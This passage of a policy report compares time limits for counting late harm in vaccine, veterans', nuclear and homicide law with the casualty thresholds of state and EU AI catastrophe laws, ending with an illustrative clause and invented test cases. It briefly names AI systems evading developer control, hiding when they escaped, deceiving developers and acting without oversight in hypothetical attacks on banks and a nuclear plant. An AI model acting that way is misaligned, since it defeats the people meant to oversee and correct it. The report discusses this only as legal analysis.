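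For a soldier who left the Gulf in June 1991, the window grew from two years to more than 35. The extensions were humane, since nobody knew what caused the illnesses or when they would stop appearing. But a single calendar deadline gives people who served at different times very different windows. Service in the region from 1990 to the present qualifies, so someone who left in June 2021 had only six months until the deadline, which the VA extended that September.

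The date of 31 December 2026 in the VA's regulation should no longer matter, because a regulation cannot take away a benefit that the statute grants. The PACT Act removed the time limit from the statute in 2022, and an undiagnosed illness can now qualify whenever it appears and to any degree. The VA left the old date in place after that, which could confuse veterans and perhaps some of the staff who decide claims.

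### Correcting errors and rewriting causation

The strongest reason to let officials revise a list is that the first version will contain mistakes. Congress wrote the seizure entry before anyone could test for the gene that Berkovic's team studied. It would be foolish to make every such correction wait for an Act of Congress, especially one that reduces payments to sick children, which few politicians would want to sponsor. Officials may not use this power, though. The 15-day limit for encephalopathy after measles vaccine, for example, has stood since 1986.

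In January 2026, under Health Secretary Kennedy, HHS dismissed half the members of the commission that must consider changes to the Table. The commission's 90-day review would offer little protection if the replacements already agreed with the Secretary. Even an independent commission may not stop a determined department. HHS went ahead with a change that the commission had unanimously voted against in 2020.

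The courts have been a better check so far. In January 2026 the CDC, the federal public health agency, cut its recommendations for six childhood vaccines without consulting its advisory committee. In March a federal judge suspended the new schedule, partly because the agency had not adequately explained why it abandoned its practice of consulting the committee. The government appealed, and according to The Vaccine Court, the appeals court heard the case on 6 October and had not decided it by 10 November.

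That case also matters for the Table, because the new schedule would no longer recommend flu vaccine for every child, and the Secretary might then argue that the vaccine no longer belonged on the Table. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether he has the power to remove a vaccine. If he removed flu vaccine, a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome 20 days after receiving it would lose both the presumption and access to the programme, and would have to sue the manufacturer, even though no finding about the syndrome had changed. The manufacturer would probably still owe the tax that funds the programme, because only Congress can repeal that tax.

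A court is most useful when officials skip a step or ignore the evidence. It may be less willing to overrule a secretary who holds the hearing, takes the comments and gives a reason for choosing the weaker studies. Grossi believes a rule likely to bankrupt the programme could be challenged as arbitrary. He may be right, but a lawsuit could take years, and people could file under the new rule in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

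Leaving every change to Congress would mainly make changes slower and more public. That is an advantage when a change would cost billions, but a drawback when someone has left children off a list by mistake. Politics would still influence the changes, as it did with RECA's boundaries, which depend a good deal on which members of Congress pressed for their own states.

Removing an entry from the Vaccine Injury Table carries different risks from adding one, so the two changes need not follow the same procedure. If an entry is wrongly removed, people with that injury have to prove causation, but they can still use the Off-Table route, and a later secretary can restore the entry and reopen cases up to eight years old. Wrongly adding a common condition could empty the fund before anyone reversed the change, and claimants with well-supported injuries would have to wait for Congress to refill it.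 A law could let officials narrow a window or add a rare injury by regulation, but require a vote in Congress when the independently estimated cost of a change exceeds a set share of the fund. If that share were 10%, or about $470 million, the shoulder entry's lifetime cost might well have been high enough to require a vote, so the law would have to specify how many years the estimate covers.

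## What AI catastrophe laws count, and whether a time window would fit them

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three use the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold of a single death. These laws set short deadlines for reporting an incident, but none of them limits how long after the incident a death or injury can appear and still count.

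### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10^26 calculations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

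- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries apparently count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

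The Act does not define "serious injury", and this gap matters more for harm that appears late than for harm from an explosion. It is unclear whether the term would cover a small cancer that doctors find early and cure, or an infection that stays dormant for years. The Vaccine Injury Table needs a detailed definition for almost every injury it lists, and special masters still have to decide disputes about them.

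New York and Illinois copied the definition. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose amended text became law in March 2026. Illinois's is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical".

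Congress could still change this. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that no federal attempt to override state AI laws has yet become a statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive.

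### "Materially contribute" and "single incident"

None of the three laws defines how large a contribution must be to count as material. The phrase seems to allow for several causes. If a model helped a group make a nerve agent, the model's developer might have contributed materially to the deaths even if the group also had a trained chemist. New York's original version was stricter. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended New York law still lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible.

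An earlier draft of SB 53 did not limit the harm to one incident. It set a threshold of more than 100 people, with harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final version halved the number of people but kept only "single incident".

The deleted words could matter a lot for slow harm. Suppose an AI system with no human supervision steals $5 million a day from bank customers for eight months, or about $1.2 billion in total. This could easily be called a scheme or a course of conduct, but a developer could argue that it was 240 incidents of $5 million each. An onset window would not settle where one incident ends and the next begins, because it limits only the time between an incident and its effects.

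### One death in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

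The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would read these words. An AI system causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This may well cover a person who would have fallen ill eventually but fell ill sooner because of the system, the kind of case that Greenland and Robins said the usual formula misses. Serious harm to health includes chronic disease and birth defects, which can both take a long time to appear. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but the draft sets no fixed sum of money.

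| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | Serious harm to property or the environment |
| Causal wording | "Materially contribute" | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
| "Single incident" condition | Yes | No |
| Limit on when harm must appear | None | None |

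The EU needs an onset window less than the American states do, because it does not have to count the people harmed. Suppose an AI system that controls a water plant lets a toxic chemical into the supply in January 2028, and one resident develops chronic kidney disease in 2034. EU investigators would have to decide whether the chemical probably caused her disease, but they would not have to wait until 51 people had fallen ill.

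These duties are only partly in operation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for one large group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has limited practical effect before then. The duty also leaves out most injuries from AI in medical devices, where slow harm seems especially likely, because under the AI Act providers of those devices report only breaches of fundamental rights.

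### Deadlines for reports

All four laws limit how long a developer can take to tell the authorities, but these limits are not onset windows.

| | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Same |
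| Illinois | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | Same |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days from becoming aware of the incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure |

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. (These extra steps match the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which have a separate reporting duty.)

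Each of these clocks starts based on what the developer knows, so a death ten years after an incident could start one. In this respect, the AI laws accommodate late harm better than the vaccine law did for Melissa Cloer, whose deadline expired before any doctor had diagnosed her disease. But the state laws don't require a developer to keep looking for late victims. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. When it removes confidential material from a published safety document, it has to keep the full version for only five years, so an investigator in 2040 might find that the pages showing what a developer understood about its model in 2027 no longer exist.

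### Forecasting a risk and counting the dead

The state threshold applies mostly before anyone is hurt. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, assess each new model against it, and regularly send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. For these duties, "more than 50 people" describes a possible disaster that the developer must consider.

The same definition applies to one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The other incidents on the list don't require a large total amount of harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts if it leads to a single injury, and a model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is hurt.

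It is unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose a frontier model helps someone release a chemical on 1 March 2027. The release seriously injures 45 people that week, and in 2031 six more develop lung disease because of it. On one reading, the risk materialised in March 2027, because the release was the kind of event that could have injured more than 50 people. The developer should have reported it then, regardless of the six later cases. On the other reading, the risk materialised only in 2031, when the number of people injured reached 51.

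The earlier date makes more sense for a law meant to warn officials quickly. It would also make an onset window almost pointless for reporting, because a window matters only if the law requires an actual count of victims, and no one would need to know the final number.

Putting a window into the definition of risk would be harmful as well as pointless. A developer might expect a certain misuse of its model to kill 30 people in the first month and another 40 through cancer over the next 30 years. A one-year window would cut the forecast total from 70 to 30, and the developer could then leave the misuse out of its safety plan. Windows are usually useful because they let officials stop counting, but nobody has to wait 30 years to make a forecast.

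California and Illinois also protect certain employees who warn about dangers from a catastrophic risk. If the definition of catastrophic risk excluded late deaths, an employee who reported that a model could help people spread a slow-acting carcinogen might lose that protection.

The case for a time window is strongest in a law that classifies harm after it has happened, especially if the classification has important consequences, because someone then has to decide when the count is final. Four things made it easier to set time limits in the compensation laws: most exposures had a date or at least a period, many people had similar injuries, somebody could afford to pay for the mistakes, and Congress or an agency could revise the rule. These advantages apply only partly to AI disasters.

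### Finding a date for the exposure

Some AI injuries are as easy to date as a vaccination. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, and no presumption of causation was needed to connect the collision with her death.

An onset window would be much harder to apply to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, blaming months of conversations with ChatGPT. The company denied responsibility and said in court that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It would be hard to say which conversation should start the window. The dispute about his earlier condition resembles the one over Margaret Whitecotton, whose small head raised the question of whether her illness began before her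 vaccination.

Neither death comes near the state threshold. The events those laws cover are usually more like the car crash. A weapon release or a destructive cyberattack tends to have a clear date, although an intruder may go undetected in a network for months and a poisoner may work slowly. A model that escapes its developer's control is the most difficult case, since it could hide when it escaped.

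But a date for the release would solve only half of the problem. In a vaccine case, the exposure is the vaccine, and the programme has to decide whether it caused the injury. In an AI case involving a chemical attack, the victims were exposed to the chemical, and the model's contribution came earlier, perhaps in a conversation a year before. An onset window could help to connect a lung disease with the chemical, but the timing of the disease would give a law no basis for presuming that the attackers needed the model.

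### Too few disasters to study

The window for Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccine drew on studies of 23 million vaccinated people. Disasters that seriously injure more than 50 people with the help of an AI model should be rare, and two of them may have nothing else in common, so there will be no comparable evidence for how long "AI injuries" take to appear. Kaplow's argument for writing a rule in advance is also weak here, because few similar cases are likely to follow.

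A drafter can avoid much of this problem by choosing a window based on the substance or the injury and ignoring the AI. The delay between radiation exposure and leukaemia does not depend on who planned the release. For a radiological weapon, a law could use RECA's minimum delays, and for a nerve agent it could use what toxicologists know about how soon symptoms appear. This would not work for a new pathogen designed with a model's help, because no one would have seen the disease before. There is also no obvious delay for the indirect effects of a cyberattack, such as a patient's death after a hospital had to postpone their operation.

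Incident reports might eventually supply some of the missing evidence for smaller and more common injuries, but the state laws as written do not require reports to include the dates on which people fell ill. The reporting forms must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state offices will publish only anonymised, combined information each year. Adding a line to the form for the date of each victim's first symptom would take little effort and would help anyone who later had to set a window.

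### Who bears the mistakes

The compensation programmes can pay for background cases out of the vaccine tax or federal money. The state AI laws pay victims nothing. They have penalties, which the attorney general of each state can seek from large developers:

| | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| California | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| New York | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million |
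| Illinois | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million |

These laws can fine a developer for failing to report an incident, making a false statement about risk or breaking its own safety plan, but they do not fine it for each death. A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, and it could easily afford a mistaken fine.

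That is a poor reason to tolerate mistakes. When the vaccine programme pays someone whose illness had another cause, the recipient has done nothing wrong and the money comes from a fund set up for the purpose. But a company penalised by mistake is wrongly found to have broken the law. The financial stakes could also grow quickly if legislators reused the threshold in a law requiring developers to pay for the harm or withdraw a model.

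### Who could revise the window

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, evidently because the legislature expected the models to change faster than its view of what counts as a catastrophe. The legislature kept the power to amend all four definitions.

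New York comes closest to the vaccine programme. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and will publish recommendations each year from 2028. Its rulemaking power might cover how to count late deaths, though a developer could argue in court that a time limit changes the definition and so needs a new law. The office would also need medical help, because financial regulators are unlikely to know how soon a nerve agent causes lasting injury. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must publish a report by January 2029 that can recommend changes to the law.

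The European Commission can revise its guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but it cannot use that guidance to add a time limit that the Act does not contain.

None of these arrangements has a commission like the one that advises on the Vaccine Injury Table, or a regular scientific review like the one Congress ordered for Agent Orange. This is the easiest of the four gaps to fill, because a legislature could create such a body in a few paragraphs.

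### Adding up presumed cases

A deeper problem, which better institutions would not fix, is that small biases in individual cases can add up to a large error in the total used for a threshold. A compensation programme can tolerate a bias towards the claimant because it decides one claim at a time.

Suppose a chemical release kills 20 people immediately. Over the next ten years, 200 of the people exposed develop a certain cancer, when officials would have expected 180 cases without the release. With the 20 extra cases, the best estimate is that the release killed or seriously injured 40 people, which is below the state threshold.

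A compensation law might presume that the release caused all 200 cancers and, like RECA, pay for many background cases (here about 180). If an AI law used the same presumption to count victims, the count would be 220, more than four times the threshold. A developer that had honestly concluded that the release harmed 40 people, and so had not reported it, might then be penalized for failing to report a catastrophe when none had occurred.

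Even if a law counted only the excess cancers, the result would still depend on the expected number, as it did with the breast cancers in Utah. If officials had expected 165 cancers instead of 180, the excess would be 35 and the total 55, so lowering one estimate by about 8% would make the event count as a catastrophe.

The window can also make the total too low. If an attack kills 48 people in a week and five more after the window closes, a compensation law would deny the presumption to five families. A threshold law would count only 48 of the 53 deaths, and the whole attack would not qualify as a catastrophe.

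AI catastrophe laws should therefore not copy the principle that close calls go to the injured person. Whether to count doubtful cases should depend on what happens when the count passes 50. If a developer only has to file a report or officials only open an investigation, counting doubtful cases does little harm and may bring out useful facts early. If the result is a penalty, the state should have to prove that the total exceeded the threshold, and presuming that each late illness belongs in the total would relieve the state of much of that burden.

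### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 addresses both presumptions and late injuries, but it deals with individual claims. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

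The claimant normally has to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and the link between them. Courts must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. None of the presumptions specifies a number of days or years, so timing is only one part of the evidence, much as it was for Jenkins in *Allen*.

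The directive's firm time limits apply to claims. A person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the manufacturer placing the product on the market, or within 25 years if they could not sue in time because a physical or psychological injury was slow to appear.

In a hypothetical case, radiotherapy software goes on sale in January 2027. In 2030 a defect in it gives a patient far too much radiation, and in 2043 she develops a second cancer. The ten-year limit ran out in January 2037, before she was ill. Because her injury was latent, she has until January 2052 to sue, as long as she does so within three years of learning what happened.

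The long limit is generous, but it runs from the sale of the product, so it has the same flaw as RECA's filing deadline. A patient who received the same overdose from the same version in 2036 would have about six years less to fall ill and sue. The effect is odder still for software, because a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. Two patients could have different deadlines because one was treated the week before a major update.

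A court can reasonably lean towards the claimant under these rules when the case concerns a single injured patient. The rules would help little in deciding whether an AI system had injured more than 50 people, for the same reason that the number of claims the VA has accepted is not the number of veterans whom Agent Orange made ill.

### A 30-day test in nuclear law

Some writers have proposed special compensation systems for AI. George Maliha, Sara Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, included no-fault systems among the options for patients injured by medical AI. The vaccine programme is one such system. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, took nuclear power as his model and proposed making developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable, up to a limit, for what he calls "critical AI occurrences",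 and requiring them to carry insurance. Both proposals mainly concern who should pay and on what terms, and neither depends on an onset window.

The nuclear law behind Trout's proposal does contain a time window, as part of a threshold. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Defendants then lose several legal defences, including the argument that they were not at fault. The Commission's regulations require a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the site. The damage test can be met if five or more people outside the site die or enter hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury. Other ways to meet it depend on the amount of damage, which may include losses the Commission finds will probably occur later.

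A 30-day window is far too short to capture cancers. An accident that made nobody ill in the first month but caused hundreds of cancers over the next 40 years could not meet the test for deaths and hospital stays, although it might qualify through property damage. The Commission decided in 1980 that the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

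The law partly offsets this by giving individual victims a different time limit. Once the Commission has declared an occurrence, a person can sue within three years of discovering an injury and its cause, even if the state's usual deadline for suing has passed. Someone who develops cancer 20 years after the accident cannot help trigger the declaration but can still benefit from it. The 30-day limit lets officials decide quickly whether the event was extraordinary, using acute injuries that are fairly easy to attribute.

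## Drafting a time window for an AI threshold and testing it on three cases

The 30-day test for nuclear accidents resembles many other American safety rules. In aviation, the eCFR defines a fatal injury as one that results in death within 30 days of the accident. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *TABLE 7-2 Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode (as of July 2014)* (2015) gives the same limit for highways and rail transit, but only 24 hours for railroads and recreational boats. Someone who dies three days after a crash therefore counts as a fatality if the crash was on a city metro but not if it was on an intercity train. This difference is unlikely to come from the injuries themselves. A short limit probably does little harm if it mainly determines when a company has to call investigators, since they would come to a serious train crash anyway.

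Under a similar rule, employers had to report an accident to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, if, within 30 days, it killed a worker or put three or more in hospital (OSHA, 1994). If an accident put two workers in hospital at first and a third two weeks later, the employer had to report it within eight hours of learning about the third. This rule combined a small casualty threshold with a time window, so it is a closer model for an AI threshold than anything in the Vaccine Injury Table.

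The 30-day limit on deaths still applies, but only to reporting. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an employer that has to keep injury records must still record a death that occurs on day 31. For COVID-19, the agency counted the 30 days from the worker's exposure to the virus at work. If a worker caught the virus at work and died after five weeks on a ventilator, such an employer would have had to record the death but not report it.

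### The year-and-a-day rule in homicide

Under a much older limit in English law, nobody could be guilty of murder or manslaughter if the victim survived more than a year and a day after the injury. *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (Wan 1997), a report for Hong Kong's Law Reform Commission, traces the period to a statute of 1278, which gave a dead person's relatives that long to bring a private prosecution. The legal historian William Holdsworth thought early courts also presumed a sufficient connection between an injury and a death within the period. If he was right, a presumption that helped the prosecution later became a bar against it.

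The usual justification for the rule was that medieval doctors could not prove what had caused a late death, but modern doctors often can. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart in Tennessee in May 1994. Surgeons revived Bowdery, but his brain had lost oxygen, and he died after 15 months in a coma. No one disputed the medical examiner's evidence that the stabbing had caused his death. In deciding Rogers's appeal, Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld his murder conviction. The US Supreme Court affirmed that decision in 2001.

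The rule could also make an attacker's sentence depend on how long the victim survived. Pamela Banyard, an English robbery victim, died after 18 months in a coma, and her attacker received ten years for attempted murder and robbery. Wan notes that he would have received a life sentence if she had died after 11 months. Britain abolished the rule in 1996.

A committee that had wanted to keep it argued that nobody should remain at risk of a murder charge almost indefinitely. Wan accepted the concern but replied that it justified a deadline on prosecutions and did not bear on what caused the death. Similarly, an AI developer may reasonably want to know when a case is closed, but a legislature can set a deadline for penalties without pretending that later deaths had another cause.

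Doctors could follow Bowdery's decline from the wound to his death, but they cannot do the same for a cancer that appears 20 years after a radiation release. Causation is still hard to prove for such a cancer, as it once was in homicide cases, so the history of the homicide rule does not show that every time limit is obsolete.

### What should start the clock

A drafter must first choose which event starts the time window. For an AI disaster, that event could be the model's output, the release of a weapon, or each victim's exposure.

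Wan discusses a bomb planted on 1 January 1991 that explodes on 2 January 1992. If the year and a day ran from the planting, the period would end almost as soon as the bomb went off. Wan reads the period as running from the injury, so the bomber would be guilty if the victim died before 3 January 1993. An AI law also needs to start its window at the injury, because an attacker might get advice from a model a year before the attack.

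Repeated exposures make it harder to choose when the window starts. In a 1908 English case, a father beat his child in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died in March 1908. The appeal court held that the jury could not convict him based on the 1906 injuries alone. Canada's version of the rule, as it stood in 1997, counted from the last event by which the accused contributed to the death. The Canadian version is a better model for an AI system that harms the same person over several months.

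The window should probably start at each person's last exposure. In an epidemic, a single start date for the whole incident would give someone infected in week ten much less time than someone infected on the first day. However, a single date would be simpler, and officials may not know when each person was exposed.

The drafter also has to decide whether the window runs to the first symptom or to death. Most of the transport and workplace rules use death, which is easier to date. But a 30-day limit on death excludes people whom intensive care keeps alive until day 31. If the law used the first symptom, as the Vaccine Injury Table does, Bowdery's death would qualify even with a one-day window.

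The definition of the window should also specify how to count days. Justia's *Presumption That Killing Not Criminal* (2017), a standard instruction for California juries, tells jurors to count the day of the incident as one whole day, whatever time it happened. If a 30-day window opens on 1 March, it closes on 30 March by this method and on 31 March if counting starts the next day. The difference could matter if the 51st victim fell ill on 31 March.

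### One window or several

A single window is easy to remember and covers harms that nobody foresaw when the law passed, but no single length suits both a nerve agent and a slow infection. Separate windows can match the medical evidence, but people may argue about which one applies.

The American transport limits vary by vehicle, although a head injury presumably takes about as long to kill a train passenger as an airline passenger. Setting one window for AI cyberattacks and another for AI weapons would be the same mistake, because a cyberattack could crash a train or release radiation, and those injuries have very different delays. A sensible compromise is a default window that officials have the power to change for a particular type of injury once evidence supports a different one.

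### Counting deaths or estimating them

Officials can count the people who have died or estimate the excess deaths. A count is easier to check because each person counted has a name and a death certificate. Counting works well for injuries that are otherwise rare, such as nerve agent poisoning.

For common diseases, it is better to estimate the excess, because some cases would have occurred anyway. But the estimate depends on a model or a comparison group, and a developer could fairly object to a penalty based on victims nobody can identify. The estimate may also include deaths that have not happened yet, some of which better treatment might prevent. A drafter can reasonably use both methods, as long as the law specifies which method applies to each disease.

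### Shifting the burden or setting an absolute limit

Under the old homicide rule, an act was "conclusively presumed" not to have caused a death that came more than a year and a day later, as Britain's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* puts it. The Act replaced the rule with a requirement that the Attorney General consent to a prosecution if the injury came more than three years before the death. Wan thought Hong Kong could do without even that requirement, partly because it is already harder for the prosecution to prove that an act caused a late death.

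Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 194*, California instead presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the injury, and the prosecution must overcome this presumption. It is unclear how much the presumption adds, since prosecutors already have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

Shifting the burden of proof could matter more in an AI law. A death inside the window would count unless the developer showed another cause, and a death outside it would count only if officials showed that the incident caused it. The Vaccine Injury Table and the Off-Table route divide the burden in a similar way. The arguments against presuming causation when a penalty is at stake still apply, so the presumption should be limited to reports and investigations.

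An absolute limit would be easier to apply and would give a final death count. But it would exclude late deaths even when their cause is obvious, as the homicide rule did. AI disasters should be rare enough for officials to examine each late death individually.

### A provisional answer, and direct evidence

Officials need an answer within weeks, but some of the facts may take years to emerge. A provisional first classification would let them answer in time and revise it later. OSHA's 1994 rule allowed a limited kind of revision, because a third hospital admission could make an old accident reportable. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics also lists a follow-up report, within a year, for some accidents in which a hazardous material kills someone.

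Criminal law reopens cases too. Wan describes Leonard Thomas, who received seven years in prison for wounding his wife with intent to murder her. When she later died of the wounds, the court allowed a murder charge because he could not have been convicted of murder while she was alive. Reopening an AI incident is easier to defend than a second trial if reopening only corrects the record. If it can also lead to a penalty, the developer needs a date after which the incident can't be reopened.

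The last choice is whether direct evidence should override the window, as a laboratory finding of the vaccine strain does for chickenpox. For AI, the evidence might be a log of a model's outputs or of the commands an AI system sent to a machine. Logs are usually good evidence of what the system did, but they may not be enough to show why a person died. A log could show that a model explained how to make a poison, but it would take a blood test to show that the poison killed a particular person. The exception should also work in the developer's favour, so that direct evidence of another cause removes a death from the count.

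### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any law or bill. It assumes a threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident.

1. Time runs separately for each person. Day 1 is the last day on which the incident exposed that person to harm.
2. The authority must count a death if the first symptom of the fatal condition appeared within one year. It may set a different period, by regulation, for a particular type of harm.
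3. The authority must leave out a death if the developer shows that it probably had another cause. It must include a death outside the period if the evidence shows that the incident probably caused it.
4. For a disease that is common without the exposure, paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply. The authority must instead add an independent panel's estimate of the excess deaths, including those still to come, and publish the panel's range.
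5. No time limit applies where a log, a laboratory result or other direct evidence shows whether the incident caused a death.
6. The authority must classify the incident provisionally within 60 days of the first report. For ten years after that, it must reconsider if new evidence could move the total across the threshold.
7. In a claim for a penalty, the state must prove that the total exceeded the threshold and may not rely on paragraph 2.

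The cases below and all their figures are invented because no real ones are available. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

### An outbreak that kills 58 people

A group uses a frontier model's help to make and release a new virus. Forty people have died by day 30 after the release, and 58 by day 90. The outbreak then ends.

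If only deaths within 30 days of the release count, the total is 40 and the outbreak does not qualify. The total is 58 with either a one-year limit or no limit. Any limit of 90 days or more classifies this outbreak correctly, so extending it past 90 days gains nothing here.

The result also depends on what the 30 days measure. Suppose 12 of the 18 people who died after day 30 had fallen ill before it. A 30-day limit on first symptoms would then count 52 deaths, and the outbreak would qualify. If the 30 days ran from each person's own infection, as OSHA's did for COVID-19, the total might be even higher, because some of the later victims caught the virus weeks after the release.

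The illustrative clause eventually counts all 58, because everyone fell ill within a year of infection. But if exactly 50 people have died when the authority makes its provisional decision, the outbreak is below the threshold, and the authority has to reconsider when the next patient dies. This is a little awkward, but better than waiting a year to make any decision.

Laboratory testing could make the window almost unnecessary here. If the virus has a distinctive genetic sequence, a test can show who caught it, and a new disease has no background cases. Officials would still have to establish that the model contributed materially to the release.

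### A radiation release with 70 extra cancers

Suppose an AI system acting without human supervision attacks a nuclear plant's computers and causes a radiation release. Twelve people die of radiation sickness within 30 days. The release exposes 20,000 people, about 8,000 of whom would have developed cancer at some point anyway. Experts expect it to cause 70 more cancers. Suppose also, to begin with, that every cancer is fatal and of a type on the law's list.

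If the law presumes that the release caused every listed cancer, the total is 12 + 8,000 + 70, or 8,082 deaths. If it counts only the excess, the total is 82. Both are above 50, but the first is almost a hundred times too high.

A one-year window does not solve this. If the 8,000 ordinary cancers were spread evenly over 50 years, about 160 would appear in the first year. Counting all of them would bring the total to 172 deaths, enough to declare a catastrophe, although the release probably caused none of the 160. RECA's minimum delays of two and five years would exclude them. If only excess cases counted, a one-year window would leave out all 70 of the later cancers, and the total would stay at 12.

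So for cancer, the method of counting matters more than the length of the window. The excess is also too small to find by counting patients. In a group of this size, chance alone could easily move the number of cancers 70 above or below the expected 8,000. If officials set the expected number 1% too high, at 8,080, the excess would disappear.

The panel would have to estimate the excess cancers from radiation doses, using studies of groups such as the Japanese bomb survivors. It would not have to wait for the cancers to appear, so it might be able to make a provisional classification within months. The estimate would be uncertain, with a range of, for example, 25 to 150 extra cancers, which would put the total between 37 and 162. That is enough to justify an investigation. A court considering a penalty would have a harder decision, although the state might still persuade it that the total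 was more likely than not to be above 50.

The estimate would not identify any of the 70 people. For an average cancer patient in the exposed group, the chance that the release caused the cancer would be 70 in 8,070, or less than 1%. This would be a weak basis for compensating that patient, but applying a threshold requires only the total.

The result also depends on the assumption that every cancer is fatal. If half the patients survived, the release would kill 12 + 35, or 47 people, and fall short of the threshold. Under the state laws, which also count serious injuries, the total would still be 82 if a cured cancer counts as a serious injury.

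A proposed federal law raises a related question about timing. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a draft by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would let a judge halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. If a cyberattack on a nuclear plant were about to happen, the release of radiation would be imminent, but most of the deaths would be decades away. A judge could apply "imminent" to either the release or the deaths. The bill could avoid this ambiguity by specifying that the incident must be imminent.

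### A dosing error in 200 hospitals

A faulty update causes an AI system to occasionally recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. Over 18 months, one patient dies in each of 200 hospitals, always within two days of the overdose.

Every death falls well within a 30-day window that starts with the overdose. The total is therefore 200 if the deaths belong to one incident, with or without a window. But if each overdose is a separate incident, there are 200 incidents with one death each, and none comes near the threshold however long the window is.

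There is a reasonable argument for each view. The update caused all the deaths, and correcting it would have prevented all of them. But they happened on different days in different places, and each hospital had its own doctors and pharmacists who might have noticed the dose.

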